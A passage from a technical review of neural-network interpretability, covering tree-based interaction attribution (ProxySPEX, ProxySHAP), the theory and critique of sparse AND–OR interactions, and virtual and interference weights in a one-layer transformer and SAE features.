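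A tree's Fourier coefficients can be computed from its leaves. For $v = 2a + 3ab$, one tree splits on $a$ and, if $a$ is present, on $b$, with leaves 0, 2 and 5. In the branch with $a$, the average is 3.5 and the coefficient of $b$ is half the difference between the leaves, (2 − 5)/2 = −1.5. In the branch without $a$, the average and the coefficient of $b$ are both zero. Averaging the two branches gives 1.75 for the empty group and −0.75 for $b$. Subtracting the branch with $a$ from the branch without it and halving the result gives −1.75 for $a$ and 0.75 for the pair, as in the earlier table. ProxySPEX adds up the coefficients of all the trees and keeps the largest. About 200 were enough to match the accuracy of the full set.

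On reviews of 256 to 512 words and on three other tasks, the trees predicted the outputs for new masks about 15% to 25% better than a sparse linear model of single inputs. With so few runs, SPEX often did worse than the linear model. With more runs, ProxySPEX kept improving after the linear model had stopped. Fitting the trees takes time, so total running time fell by less than a factor of ten, by a factor of about three for DistilBERT and five for CLIP, which matches images with captions.

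Trees fit functions poorly when the interactions aren't nested. Suppose the output is 1 if the mask keeps exactly one of two words, and 0 otherwise. Splitting on either word alone leaves an average of 0.5 on both sides, so the first split seems useless. Butler and colleagues confirmed this weakness on artificial functions made of ten interactions, each among five inputs, with no interactions among smaller subsets of those five.

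### Interactions between attention heads

Butler and colleagues also used ProxySPEX with training images, instead of words, as the inputs. They drew on 300,000 existing training runs of an image classifier, each on a random half of 50,000 images. ProxySPEX found groups of similar images that were redundant, and groups of images from different classes that seemed to help the classifier only in combination.

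An application more relevant to interpreting transformers used the attention heads of Llama 3.1 8B as inputs. The value function was the model's accuracy on 120 multiple-choice questions about US history. In each of three experiments, Butler and colleagues took 96 heads from three neighbouring layers, set the outputs of random subsets to zero 5,000 times, and fitted the trees to the resulting accuracies. They then used the fitted function to decide which heads to keep. On the remaining 111 questions, the pruned models did better than models pruned with a linear fit or by taking the best of 5,000 random subsets. According to the 2026 summary, pruning could also improve on the full model's accuracy, though a single question out of 111 changes accuracy by almost a percentage point.

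Heads in layers 1–3 contributed mostly independently. Interactions became more important in layers 14–16 and 30–32, and most were between heads in the same layer. This is one of the few measurements of how components interact at different depths, but the experiment's design may have created some of the interactions. After removing heads, the researchers scaled up the output of the remaining heads in the same layer. Each head's contribution therefore depended on how many other heads in its layer remained, which is itself an interaction within the layer. The same scaling applied at every depth, so it doesn't easily explain the increase in later layers.

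The results show that the effect of removing one head depends on whether another is present. Unlike a list of feature pairs in an attention score, they don't show what information either head carries.

### From fitted trees to Shapley and Banzhaf scores

The same trees can supply the interaction indices of the previous section. The conversion is simple for Banzhaf interactions, where a group $T$ with $s$ members has the score $(-2)^s F(T)$. In the example, the pair gets 4 × 0.75 = 3.

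This conversion also shows a danger in keeping only the largest coefficients. A triple with a Fourier coefficient of 0.1 accounts for only 0.01 of the squared output, so a short list may omit it, but its Banzhaf score is −0.8. Thies and colleagues avoid this problem in ProxySHAP by calculating each index directly from the tree leaves. They describe ProxySPEX as keeping enough coefficients to cover 95% of the squared total, partly because a tree of depth $d$ can have up to $4^d$ of them. When they raised this cutoff towards 100%, ProxySPEX's results approached those of ProxySHAP but required much more computation.

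For the same number of model runs, ProxySHAP's errors were often orders of magnitude smaller than those of ProxySPEX and the main regression method. Calculating scores from the leaves was usually between two and more than 10,000 times faster than calculating them from the Fourier coefficients. In tests with CLIP on roughly 60 to 72 image patches and words, ProxySHAP without its sampling correction gave better explanations than ProxySPEX in about a tenth of the time.

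These tests cover many datasets but provide limited evidence about long prompts. The language tests all used DistilBERT on movie reviews. The largest tests, with 1,617 and 1,776 inputs, used tabular data, and the models being explained were boosted trees, which a tree-based imitation should fit unusually well. ProxySHAP kept its advantage on other kinds of models, but most of those tests had far fewer inputs.

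### What a good fit says about sparsity

SPEX assumes sparsity, and good predictions on new masks support that assumption. If thousands of groups mattered equally, about 100 coefficients could not predict the output for 10,000 new masks. Where the fit is good, as on reviews of up to 63 words, a short list of coefficients therefore describes how the output responds to random masking of that text.

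The evidence weakens as the texts get longer. SPEX found an average of 370 coefficients for the shortest reviews and 82 for the longest, while the $R^2$ fell from 1.00 to 0.71. SPEX probably missed many of the smaller interactions in the longer reviews, since longer reviews are unlikely to involve fewer interactions. Kang and colleagues also report that only about $10^{-100}$ percent of the possible coefficients were non-zero. This figure means little because a text of 500 words has about $10^{150}$ possible groups, so any list short enough to compute would be a negligible fraction of them.

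Random masks also make large groups hard to detect. If a mask keeps each of 1,000 words with probability one half, it will almost always keep between 450 and 550, so the masked prompts are very different from the real prompt, which contains every word. Suppose the output rises by 1 only when ten particular words are all present. A random mask keeps all ten about once in 1,024 cases, so this effect contributes about 1/256 as much variance as a single word with an effect of the same size. An explanation could miss it and still have an excellent $R^2$, even though deleting any one of the ten words from the real prompt would remove the whole effect. The finding that important interactions involve few words may therefore be partly a result of using random masks.

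The interactions found also depend on which output is measured. If a model's probability for an answer is the product of two factors that depend on different sentences, the sentences interact. Taking the logarithm of the probability turns the product into a sum, which removes the interaction. Both descriptions are valid, but their interaction counts aren't comparable.

ProxySPEX identifies which combinations of inputs matter, and Butler and colleagues treat explaining how the model computes with them as a separate task. An interaction between "never" and "fails" could come from one feature pair in one head or from hundreds of neurons across many layers, and the outputs on masked text might be identical in both cases.

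A short list of interactions for each prompt also does not guarantee a short list for the whole model. SPEX and ProxySPEX analyze each prompt separately, and neither paper measures how often the same interaction recurs across prompts. One discouraging hint comes from the trolley problem, where Llama 3.2 3B failed on the same prompt almost as often as GPT-4o mini but had different strongest interactions, including one among the words "you haven't yet" in the final sentence. Deleting that sentence raised Llama's accuracy from 11.8% to 20.8%.

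## The claim that networks encode a few AND and OR interactions

SPEX assumes that only a few small groups of inputs matter and then searches for them. Quanshi Zhang's group at Shanghai Jiao Tong University claims to have proved that sparsity follows from ordinary properties of well-trained networks, whatever their architecture.

Ren, Li and colleagues began by observing, in *Defining and Quantifying the Emergence of Sparse Concepts in DNNs*, that 10 to 100 interactions were usually enough to approximate a network's output on every masked version of an input. The networks were small and classified table rows, short sentences or images. The group counts the effect of a single input variable as an interaction of order one, so its totals include effects that involve no combination of variables.

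### The theorem and its conditions

The main theorem comes from Ren, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Interaction Primitives*. For an input with $n$ parts, let $u(S)$ be the output when only the set $S$ is kept, minus the output when everything is masked. Let $I(S)$ be the Möbius coefficient of $S$, and let $\bar u(m)$ be the average of $u(S)$ over all sets of $m$ inputs. The theorem has three conditions:

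1. **No very high orders.** $I(S) = 0$ for every set with more than $M$ members, where $M < n$. This holds if all the network's derivatives above order $M$ vanish.
2. **Confidence rises as less is hidden.** $\bar u(m') \le \bar u(m)$ whenever $m' \le m$.
3. **Confidence does not fall too fast under masking.** $\bar u(m') \ge (m'/m)^p\, \bar u(m)$ for some constant $p$. With $p = 1$, keeping half of the inputs must preserve at least half of the effect on average. With $p = 2$, it must preserve at least a quarter.

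The number $R_k$ of interactions of order $k$ with a strength of at least $\tau$ then satisfies

$$R_k \le \frac{\bar u(1)}{\tau\,|\eta_k|}\,\left|\lambda_k\, n^{p+\delta} + \text{lower powers of } n\right|$$

Here $\eta_k$ is the sum of all order-$k$ interactions divided by the sum of their absolute values, so it is close to zero when positive and negative interactions cancel. The factor $\lambda_k$ lies between −1 and 1, and $\delta$ is a correction to the exponent.

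Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the Dynamics of a DNN Learning Symbolic Interactions*, summarise the bound as growing like $n^\xi/\tau$, with $\xi$ usually between 1.9 and 2.2. For 1,000 words, $n^\xi$ is between half a million and four million. That is a tiny fraction of the $2^{1000}$ possible interactions, but still too many for a person to read.

### Why the bound follows, and where it is weak

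The proof works with the total $A_k$ of all interactions of order $k$:

1. Conditions 2 and 3 keep the average output $\bar u(m)$ between zero and $m^p\,\bar u(1)$.
2. A random set of $m$ inputs contains a given group of $k$ with probability $\binom{m}{k}/\binom{n}{k}$. The average output is therefore the sum of the totals $A_k$, each multiplied by this probability.
3. Condition 1 leaves only $M$ unknown totals, and they have to satisfy the limits in step 1 for more than $M$ values of $m$. This restricts how large they can be.
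4. If interactions of the same order don't cancel much, a limit on their total also limits their number. For example, if their absolute strengths add up to 10, at most 20 can have a strength of 0.5 or more.

Step 3 gives a useful limit when $M$ is much smaller than $n$. But Ren, Gao and colleagues tested the bound on ten words with $M = 9$, where condition 1 excludes only one of the 1,023 possible interactions. A made-up function shows how little the conditions then guarantee. Its output depends only on how many of the ten inputs are kept:

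| Kept | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 0 | 0.95 | 2.05 | 2.95 | 4.05 | 5 | 5.95 | 7.05 | 7.95 | 9.05 | 10 |

This function meets all three conditions with $M = 9$ and $p = 1.2$. Yet 977 of its 1,023 interactions exceed 5% of the strongest one, the threshold Ren, Gao and colleagues use for a "salient" interaction in language models. The theorem still holds because $\delta$ can grow to about 1.6, but the bound is then too high to be useful.

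The function is almost a straight line. It never deviates by more than 0.05, or 0.5% of the full output. Without these deviations, ten single-input effects would describe it exactly. The deviations matter so much because a Möbius coefficient adds and subtracts hundreds of outputs.

The group's newer version of the theory avoids this problem. *Mathematical Principles and Experimental Discoveries of the Emergence of Symbolic Patterns* (Zhang, Ren and Lou, 2026) keeps condition 2 and replaces the other two with a smoothness condition, which lets the slope of the average output change by at most $C/n$ from one step to the next. It also allows the explanation to differ from each output by a small amount $\epsilon$, which would cover the deviations in the example.

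The new bound is $U = B/(\eta\epsilon)$, where $B$ is the smallest sum of the absolute totals for each order that can reproduce the average outputs to within $\epsilon$. Zhang and colleagues calculated $B$ for 10,000 randomly generated output curves and reported the 95th percentile, so their figures cover most curves but not all. They have no theoretical value for $\eta$ either, but in language models it averaged 0.376 and was above 0.1 for 96.6% of inputs.

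### AND and OR in one sentence

The theorem concerns Möbius coefficients, which the group calls AND interactions because they take effect only when every member of the set is present. The group later added OR interactions, which take effect when at least one member is present. For example, a sentiment classifier reading "The dull, dreary film was a wild goose chase" might have an AND interaction of −2 for "wild", "goose" and "chase" and an OR interaction of −1 for "dull" and "dreary".

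| Masked words | AND effect | OR effect | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | −2 | −1 | −3 |
| "goose" | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| "dull" | −2 | −1 | −3 |
| "dull", "dreary" | −2 | 0 | −2 |

Either "dull" or "dreary" is enough for the classifier to label the film boring. Without OR interactions, describing this would take three Möbius coefficients (−1 for each word and +1 for the pair), and describing an OR of ten words would take 1,023.

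To use both kinds, one has to divide the output $v(S)$ for every masked input into a part explained by ANDs and a part explained by ORs:

$$v_{and}(S) = \tfrac12 v(S) + \gamma_S, \qquad v_{or}(S) = \tfrac12 v(S) - \gamma_S$$

Ten inputs give 1,024 numbers $\gamma_S$ to choose. The AND interactions are the Möbius coefficients of $v_{and}$, and the OR interactions come from a similar formula for $v_{or}$, with kept and masked inputs swapped. Together they reproduce every output exactly for any choice of $\gamma$. The group chooses the $\gamma$ that minimises the sum of the absolute values of all the interactions.

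### How many interactions language models need

Ren, Gao and colleagues tested three language models on 1,000 sentence openings from SQuAD, a question-answering dataset. They masked ten meaningful words in each opening and measured the model's confidence in the next word. The counts below are averages and include only AND interactions.

| Model | Sentences meeting condition 2 | Salient interactions if met | Salient interactions if not met |
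|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-1.3B | 90% | 29 | 43 |
| LLaMA-7B | 85% | 51 | 80 |
| Aquila-7B | 87% | 30 | 66 |

The real counts were well below the theoretical bound, which averaged 184 to 293. Sentences that failed condition 2 also had fairly few salient interactions, which suggests that the sparsity doesn't depend on the theorem applying. For condition 3, the average $p$ was about 1.1 to 1.2.

These sentences were favourable cases because the researchers discarded any for which the model had low confidence or predicted a word such as "the". They also masked only selected words in each sentence, so even the most heavily masked version kept much of its context.

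Zhang and colleagues later tested newer language models with up to 14 billion parameters, from the Qwen2.5, DeepSeek-R1-distilled and Phi-4 families, along with image and 3D-shape classifiers. They used AND and OR interactions among nine or ten inputs. The average number of salient interactions ranged from 10 to 79 across models and did not clearly depend on model size. The 100 strongest interactions predicted the outputs for all masked versions of the input with an $R^2$ of 0.997.

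This very good fit doesn't show how much the combinations contribute. Separate effects alone can sometimes explain nearly all of the variation, as Ma and colleagues found with SAE features. A fairer test of the AND–OR account would compare its fit with that of ten single-word effects.

The conditions are most likely to fail on tasks where every input matters. Ren, Gao and colleagues trained a small network to judge whether a string of ten digits contains an odd number of 1s, and $p$ rose to between 9.9 and 19.7. They describe such tasks as special cases, but language models now write code and proofs, where changing one symbol can make the whole answer wrong. Results from predicting the next word of encyclopedia-style sentences are poor evidence that the conditions hold there.

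### How much of the sparsity comes from the fit

The group makes several choices that shorten the list of salient interactions. Ren, Li and colleagues adjusted the values that stand for a masked input, within a narrow range around the average, to make the interactions sparser. The group also fits $\gamma$ by minimising the interactions' total strength, and it removes small deviations in the outputs, which it treats as noise. In the language-model tests, this removal could change each output by up to 4% of the full effect. In the ten-input function above, that limit would be 0.4, enough to remove every deviation and reduce the number of salient interactions from 977 to ten.

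Removing noise is reasonable, given how much Möbius coefficients amplify small errors, but the resulting count describes a smoothed version of the network.

The AND–OR split has a more serious problem, because different lists can be equally sparse. Suppose the output is simply $x_1 + x_2$, where each input is 1 if kept and 0 if masked. One can describe it with two single-input effects of 1. One can also describe it with an AND of 1 and an OR of 1 for the pair:

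| Inputs kept | Output | AND | OR |
|---|---|---|---|
| neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| one | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| both | 2 | 1 | 1 |

Both descriptions have two entries and a total strength of 2, so the fitting criterion does not distinguish between them, even though the first contains no joint effects and the second contains only joint effects.

The group itself found that this kind of ambiguity matters in practice. In *Defining and Extracting Generalizable Interaction Primitives from DNNs*, Chen, Lou and colleagues (2024) ran the fit twice on the same BERT model and the same sentences, changing only the starting values of $\gamma$. The two lists of top interactions overlapped by 21%. The loss is a sum of absolute values of linear expressions, which has no separate local minima, so either many different lists are equally good or the fit stopped too early. Chen and colleagues instead attribute the low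 overlap to different local minima.

The proposed remedy is to fit several models at once. For each set of inputs, the loss mainly penalises the largest interaction across the models, so once one model has an interaction, giving it to the others adds little to the loss. Fitting the models together produced more shared interactions than fitting them separately. This is a sensible way to choose between equally good lists, but the loss rewards overlap, so the overlap is weaker evidence that the models work alike.

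The group's later papers still use the single-model fit. *Revisiting Generalization Power of a DNN in Terms of Symbolic Interactions* (2025) uses it to study how well networks generalise, and *Randomness of Low-Layer Parameters Determines Confusing Samples in Terms of Interaction Representations* (2025) uses it to study which inputs confuse them. Three papers from 2026 apply it to fine-tuning (*Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs*), changes in prompt wording (*Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*), and removing parameters (*How Does Parameter Pruning Reshape DNN Representations?*).

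Ren, Zhang and colleagues present the theory as an answer to critics such as Rudin, who warned that inaccurate explanations of trained networks could cause harm in high-stakes uses. They reply that AND–OR interactions match the network's output on every masked input, are few, and recur across inputs. But they point out that a simple substitute can match a network's outputs without using the same inference patterns. This caveat applies to their own substitute too. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that AND–OR interactions are only one possible representation and are not fully equivalent to the function the network computes.

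### Two phases of training

Ren, Zhang and colleagues report that the interactions change systematically during training in image, text and 3D-shape classifiers, which one might not expect if the interactions were only a product of the fit. An untrained network has mostly medium-order interactions. In the first phase of training, these shrink and low-order ones grow. In the second phase, the network gradually acquires interactions of increasingly high order. This phase begins at about the time the gap between training and test loss starts to widen, so the researchers link it to overfitting.

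To explain the second phase, they treat training as a regression towards the final network's interactions, under noise that gradually fades. They assume that the noise variance for an interaction among $k$ inputs is $2^k\sigma^2$, so it doubles with each extra input. If one ignores the overlap between interactions, the regression gives each one a share $1/(1 + 4^k\sigma^2)$ of its final strength:

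| Noise $\sigma^2$ | Order 1 | Order 3 | Order 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 71% | 14% | 1% |
| 0.01 | 96% | 61% | 9% |
| 0.001 | 100% | 94% | 49% |

Low-order interactions therefore appear first. The full calculation matched the measured distributions well, but its inputs included the final interactions from the trained network and the noise level that fitted best at each stage. This makes it better at explaining the sequence in which interactions appear than at predicting which ones a network will learn.

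Zhang and colleagues tested the link to overfitting by training two image classifiers of the same design on separate halves of a dataset. They counted an interaction in the first network as generalisable if the second had it too. Measured by strength, more than 70% of the first-order interactions were generalisable, compared with about 33% of the sixth-order ones.

The first phase of training, in which interactions shift from medium to low orders, is relevant to whether untrained networks would also look sparse. If the outputs for masked inputs were pure noise, most of the interactions among ten inputs would be salient, and their total strength would peak at order six, much like the medium-order peak in untrained networks. But an untrained network can be smoother than pure noise, and the shift to lower orders doesn't show how many interactions are salient. The best control would apply the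 same masks, fitting procedure and threshold to networks before and after training.

Even if untrained networks failed that control, meeting the theorem's conditions would not show that a network had learned anything. A sum of ten inputs with random positive weights meets all three conditions and has only ten interactions.

### Whether the same interactions recur

Li and Zhang (2023), in *Does a Neural Network Really Encode Symbolic Concepts?*, considered whether interactions are just a mathematical way of rewriting the output. They reasoned that real concepts should recur, so they collected the most frequent interactions in each category of inputs into a dictionary. With 30 to 100 entries, the dictionary usually covered more than 60–80% of the salient interactions in an input. When an interaction recurred, it usually pushed the output in the same direction.

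Interactions recurred less when Li and Zhang trained networks on wrong labels or noisy inputs. This is a useful control because the outputs of those networks can also be written exactly as sums of interactions. The drop suggests that recurring interactions reflect regularities the network has learned from the data.

Zhang and colleagues repeated the test on photos of faces with glasses and on 3D models of motorbikes. Dictionaries of 100 interactions covered 83% of the salient interactions for the faces and 69% for the motorbikes. But each face or motorbike had the same nine labelled parts, such as "left eye" or "front wheel", which allow only 1,022 AND and OR interactions. A dictionary of 100 for a single category therefore contained about a tenth of all possible interactions. Ordinary text has no such fixed parts, since the fifth word of one prompt doesn't correspond to the fifth word of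 another.

Evidence on whether different models encode the same interactions is mixed. Li and Zhang found that 50–95% of one network's salient interactions also appeared in another network trained for the same task, compared with less than 5% for random sets of interactions. Random sets are a weak baseline because they contain mostly medium-order interactions, while two trained networks are likely to share many single-input effects. Using a measure that also compares the interactions' strengths, Ren, Li and colleagues found similarities of just 0.25 to 0.60 between networks that differed only in their starting weights. In the 2026 comparison of language models, pairs such as Qwen2.5-7B and a DeepSeek-distilled Llama also shared first- and second-order interactions the most.

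The theorem limits the number of interactions for only one input at a time, so it allows a network to encode a very large number across all inputs. Ren, Gao and colleagues argue that interactions must recur across inputs, because otherwise a network would have to encode that many. But Ren, Li and colleagues themselves note that different inputs mainly trigger different sets of interactions.

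## Counting every virtual weight in a one-layer transformer

Researchers have to extract AND–OR interactions again for each input, but a model's weights are the same for every input, so a complete list of the connections they create would cover all inputs. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) made such a list for a transformer small enough to write out in full. They could remove most of the entries with almost no loss in performance, but the useful entries that remained still outnumbered the model's parameters.

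### Virtual weights and interference

A virtual weight is the direct effect of one unit on another, found by multiplying the weight matrices that link them. If a feature writes along direction $d$ in the residual stream and a later feature reads direction $e$, their virtual weight is $d \cdot e$. Since all features share the same few dimensions, almost every pair has a non-zero virtual weight, whether or not the connection is useful. Interference weights are the virtual weights that are irrelevant or harmful to the model's behaviour.

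The pentagon from the toy model of superposition shows how they arise. Suppose a network stores five features in two dimensions and should output each one unchanged. It needs only five virtual weights, one from each feature to itself. But the directions are 72 or 144 degrees apart, so it gets 25:

| From a feature to | Number | Virtual weight |
|---|---|---|
| itself | 5 | 1 |
| a neighbour | 10 | 0.31 |
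| a non-neighbour | 10 | −0.81 |

The weights of −0.81 are large, but they do no harm when only one feature is active, because the output passes through a ReLU. They matter only when two such features are active together, which is rare if features are sparse.

Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, trained larger networks of this kind. In one experiment with 100 features in 20 dimensions, they trained two copies from different random starts. The useful weights were clearly positive in both copies, while the interference weights in one were unrelated to those in the other. In a harder task, they trained a 16-dimensional network to imitate a sparse table of connections among 128 features. In that network, the useful and interference weights overlapped in size, so no size threshold could separate them.

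A third experiment used two groups of 100 features, and features from different groups never occurred together. The virtual weights between the groups varied more than those within each group, and some were very large and negative. This makes sense because training penalises only interference that occurs. The largest entries in a table can therefore be ones the network never uses. Olah and colleagues present all of this as preliminary and ask readers to have low confidence in it. Toy networks also can't show how common such weights are in a language model.

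### Six families of weights

Turner and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer with four attention heads, a residual stream of 256 dimensions and a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens. It has no biases or normalisation, so every path through it is a fixed product of matrices. They replaced the MLP's 1,024 neurons with a transcoder of 4,096 features. A correction term adds back whatever the transcoder misses, which keeps the output exact, but they didn't analyse that term.

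The inputs are the 4,096 tokens and 1,024 positions in the text. The outputs are logits, the scores that the model gives each possible next token before the final softmax. Six families of virtual weights connect them:

| Family | Number of weights |
|---|---|
| Input to logit, directly | 21.0 million |
| Input to feature, directly | 21.0 million |
| Feature to logit | 16.8 million |
| Input to logit, through a head | 83.9 million |
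| Input to feature, through a head | 83.9 million |
| Query–key, from a pair of inputs to an attention score | 104.9 million |

There are about 331 million virtual weights in total, compared with 2.9 million parameters in the original model. The first five families are linear, although attention weights scale the two that pass through heads. Only the query–key family is bilinear.

This model's attention scores are unusually simple. Each place in the text has just one token and one position, so a head's score for two places is exactly the sum of four weights: token with token, token with position, position with token and position with position. But each head has a table of 26 million such weights, which is far too many to read.

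### Effectiveness and helpfulness

Turner and colleagues measured two properties of each weight. Effectiveness is the size of its effect on the model's predictions. It is an estimate of the KL divergence between the model's outputs with and without the weight:

$$\text{effectiveness}(w) = \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}_p(a)\big]$$

Here $a$ lists how much the weight contributes to each logit, and the variance counts each token in proportion to its predicted probability $p$. A weight that raised every logit equally would have an effectiveness of zero, because the softmax ignores such a change. For a weight that feeds a single logit $j$, the formula becomes

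$$\tfrac12\, w^2\; \mathbb{E}\big[s^2\, p_j(1-p_j)\big]$$

where $s$ is the activation of the weight's source. Two made-up weights show how little size alone can mean:

| Weight | Probability of the target token | Effectiveness while the source is active ($s = 1$) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 30% | 0.026 |
| 1 | 0.01% | 0.00005 |

The second weight is twice as large but about 500 times less effective, because the token it votes for is hardly ever plausible.

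A weight's helpfulness is how much removing it raises the model's loss on average. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the actual next token. A weight is harmful if removing it lowers the loss.

Removing the first weight in the table raises the loss by 0.37 when the weight's target token comes next and lowers it by 0.13 when another token does. The weight is therefore helpful on average only if its target comes next more than about 25% of the time. Most weights likewise help on some tokens and hurt on others, so it takes a lot of data to tell whether a weight helps on average. Turner and colleagues estimated the effectiveness of all 331 million weights in one pass over 537 million tokens, but they measured helpfulness in all six families only for samples of weights, using a billion tokens.

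### The token that never follows "IN"

The training text includes academic titles in capitals, and the model can complete the word ACETYLCHOLINE by predicting "E" after "IN". The direct path gives its highest score to "Mrs", the attention path to "ely" and the MLP path to "ATION". But "E" scores fairly well on all three, so it has the highest total when the model adds the scores together.

The largest direct weight from the token "IN" favors the output "utions". That token never follows "IN" in the training data, so whenever this weight affects the prediction, it makes the prediction worse. It is about a thousand times less effective than the most effective weights from "IN". Sorting by effectiveness moves "utions" far down the list and puts "E" second, behind "T", which follows "IN" more often. The other top entries are also plausible upper-case continuations.

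This is convincing evidence of interference because both ends of the weight are ordinary tokens, so it doesn't depend on a dictionary of learned features. If researchers find a strange connection between two SAE features, they may have misunderstood one of the features.

A weight's size is sometimes a good guide to how helpful it is. One transcoder feature responds to Chinese text, and its largest weights, which promote the expected characters and bytes, are also among the most helpful. Size is a worse guide for a feature that responds to word endings in French and other European languages, because the feature's largest weights promote Arabic-script tokens. Sorting by effectiveness moves these weights down, but some harmful weights remain among the helpful ones near the top.

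A third feature is strongly active only on line breaks, mostly in lists of declarations in computer code. Its largest positive weights come from positions in the text, but they have little net effect because position also reaches the feature through attention, and the two contributions nearly cancel. The weights that most affect the feature are the one from the line-break token and negative ones from other whitespace tokens. Attention supplies similar evidence of code at line breaks and at other whitespace, and the negative weights stop the feature from responding to the other whitespace. The feature thus depends on a combination of context and current token, although the network only adds their contributions and applies a threshold.

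### When a query–key weight matters

For a query–key weight, the effect on the output also depends on the softmax and on what the head copies. Suppose a head gives a token a share $A$ of its attention, and a weight $w$ contributes to that token's score. Without the weight, the share would be

$$A' = \frac{A\,e^{-w}}{1 - A\,(1-e^{-w})}$$

For $w = 1$, this gives:

| Attention with the weight | Attention without it |
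|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.04% |
| 50% | 27% |
| 99.9% | 99.7% |

The weight makes a big difference only if the head's attention is divided among several tokens, and even then it doesn't change the output if those tokens all carry the same information. The softmax moves the lost attention to other tokens, so the effect on the output is proportional to $v_k - \bar v$, where $v_k$ is what the head would write if it attended only to this token and $\bar v$ is what it writes now.

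The estimate of effectiveness for query–key weights is approximate because it treats repeated uses of a weight in the same text as independent and assumes that small shifts of attention don't switch transcoder features on or off.

Turner and colleagues compared effectiveness with helpfulness for 1,111 weights from the six families. Query–key weights, like others that feed the model's internal parts, were generally less effective and less helpful than weights that feed the logits directly. But in every family, the least effective weights had almost no effect on the loss, those in the middle were a mix of helpful and harmful, and the most effective were all helpful. The best helpful weight in each family was at least ten times as effective as any harmful one in the sample. When they sorted by size instead, both helpful and harmful weights occurred across the whole range, and only some families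 had a gap at the top. A sample of this size could still miss rare harmful weights with large effects.

### Pruning and what remains

The next experiment removed weights from the expanded model, starting with the least effective, and measured the loss on new text. The loss is in nats, the unit that results from using natural logarithms.

| Weights kept | Number | Increase in loss |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 182 million | 0.0001 nats |
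| 30% | 99 million | 0.01 nats |
| 15% | 50 million | 0.07 nats |

Removing 70% of the weights raises the loss by about 0.01 nats, and removing 85% raises it by 0.07, which the paper's introduction rounds to 0.1. The model's loss is 3.38 nats, while guessing all tokens with equal probability would give 8.32, so an increase of 0.07 loses only 1.4% of the model's improvement over guessing. Removing the smallest weights first worked much worse at every level. But performance was poor with only 1% of the weights, roughly as many as the original model has parameters, even when the researchers kept the most effective ones.

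A better measure of importance might have allowed more pruning, so Turner and colleagues also estimated how many weights are helpful. In a random sample of 7,765 weights, 47.6% had a positive average effect, which corresponds to about 158 million in the whole model. Counting only clear cases still leaves tens of millions. Many of those contribute very little, so the team calculated how many weights it would take to keep most of the total helpfulness. Keeping 90% would take 2.4% of the weights, or about 8 million, and keeping 99% would take 13.6%, or about 45 million. Even 8 million is nearly three times the number of parameters in the original model.

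These estimates come from removing one weight at a time, so they don't show the effect of removing many together. Weights that cancel each other could inflate the count. In the line-break feature, for example, removing the position input from one path would change the feature's input considerably, but removing it from both would change that input much less.

The researchers mainly blame the units they used. They had to describe the input as single tokens, but the model may work with broader groups, such as tokens that end a word and tokens that begin one. If so, parts of the table may be low-rank without being sparse, as in attention, and counting entries would overstate their complexity.

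The transcoder is another weak point because several of its features each respond to unrelated things, and the four heads probably do too. Better features might shorten the list, but Turner and colleagues suspect that better scores for the same weights would not help much. They also stopped training the transformer while its loss was still falling, and a fully trained model might have a different share of harmful weights.

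### Reading SAE features from weights alone

If the largest virtual weights can be useless, methods that rely only on weights need checking. Liu and Deng describe SAE features in Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 from their weights alone, without looking at which texts activate them. They multiply the direction a feature writes by the model's output weights to find the tokens it promotes, and compare the direction it reads with the token embeddings to find the tokens that activate it. They count a feature as semantic if its top tokens are similar in spelling and meaning and stand out clearly from the rest.

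On the output side, about a quarter of features in the two Gemma models and a fifth in Llama passed. These shares depend on thresholds that Liu and Deng set using a reference layer, so the differences between layers are more informative. In Gemma, which uses one embedding table for input and output, semantic features were most common in the first and last layers. In Llama, which has separate tables, early features mostly matched input tokens, and late features mostly matched output tokens. Removing a semantic feature changed the logit of its top token by a median of 0.8 to 7.1, depending on the layer, compared with at most 0.13 for control features. The token lists therefore often describe a real effect, as with the Chinese feature in the small model.

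For attention, they computed the weight $s_{ij}$ between every pair of features in each head of the next layer. For each query feature, they then applied a softmax over all key features, as if the query could attend to every feature in the dictionary at once. A query specialist is a feature that gives more than 95% of this simulated attention to ten key features in at least one head. A key hub is a feature that receives, on average, more than 25% of the simulated attention from each of its ten strongest queries.

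| Model | Query specialists | Key hubs |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 2B | 39.5% | 2.9% |
| Gemma-2 9B | 53.8% | 6.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.8% | 0.9% |

In these results, many features appear to have short lists of partners, but in a running model, positions in the text compete for attention, not single features. The simulation also includes thousands of features that may never occur before the query feature. Suppose a query feature has a weight of 12 with ten key features that never precede it, and a weight of 8 with an eleventh that often does. The simulation gives the eleventh 0.2% of the attention. In a text where its only competitor scores 2, the eleventh would get 99.8%. Liu and Deng acknowledge that their simulated competition is stricter than the real one, and suggest this as one reason for Llama's low figures, since its dictionary has twice as many features as Gemma-2 9B's.

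They also tested the flagged features in the running models. Removing a query specialist changed the attention pattern of the predicted head more than removing a control feature did, by a median factor of 43 to 2,161 depending on the layer. For key hubs, the factor was 9 to 37. Some of this difference may come from the choice of texts, because each test used the text on which the flagged feature was most active. The control feature was active at the same place and wrote a vector of similar length per unit of activation, but it may have been much less active there. The tests also didn't check whether the attention had gone to the ten key features that the weights predicted, so they support the claim that these features affect attention but provide little evidence about which pairs are responsible.

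The weights do seem to contain information in aggregate. The number of specialists in Gemma rises and falls every two layers, which matches how its layers alternate between attention to nearby text and attention to the full text. Llama's layers don't alternate this way, and its number of specialists doesn't follow this pattern.

### Adding data on which features occur together

Anyone who ranks feature pairs by weight alone risks putting pairs like "IN" and "utions" at the top. The simplest remedy is to multiply each weight by a measure of how often and how strongly its two features are active together. Anthropic's team does this for connections between transcoder features with a score called TWERA (target-weighted expected residual attribution):

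$$\text{TWERA}_{ij} = V_{ij}\;\frac{\mathbb{E}[z_i z_j]}{\mathbb{E}[z_j]}$$

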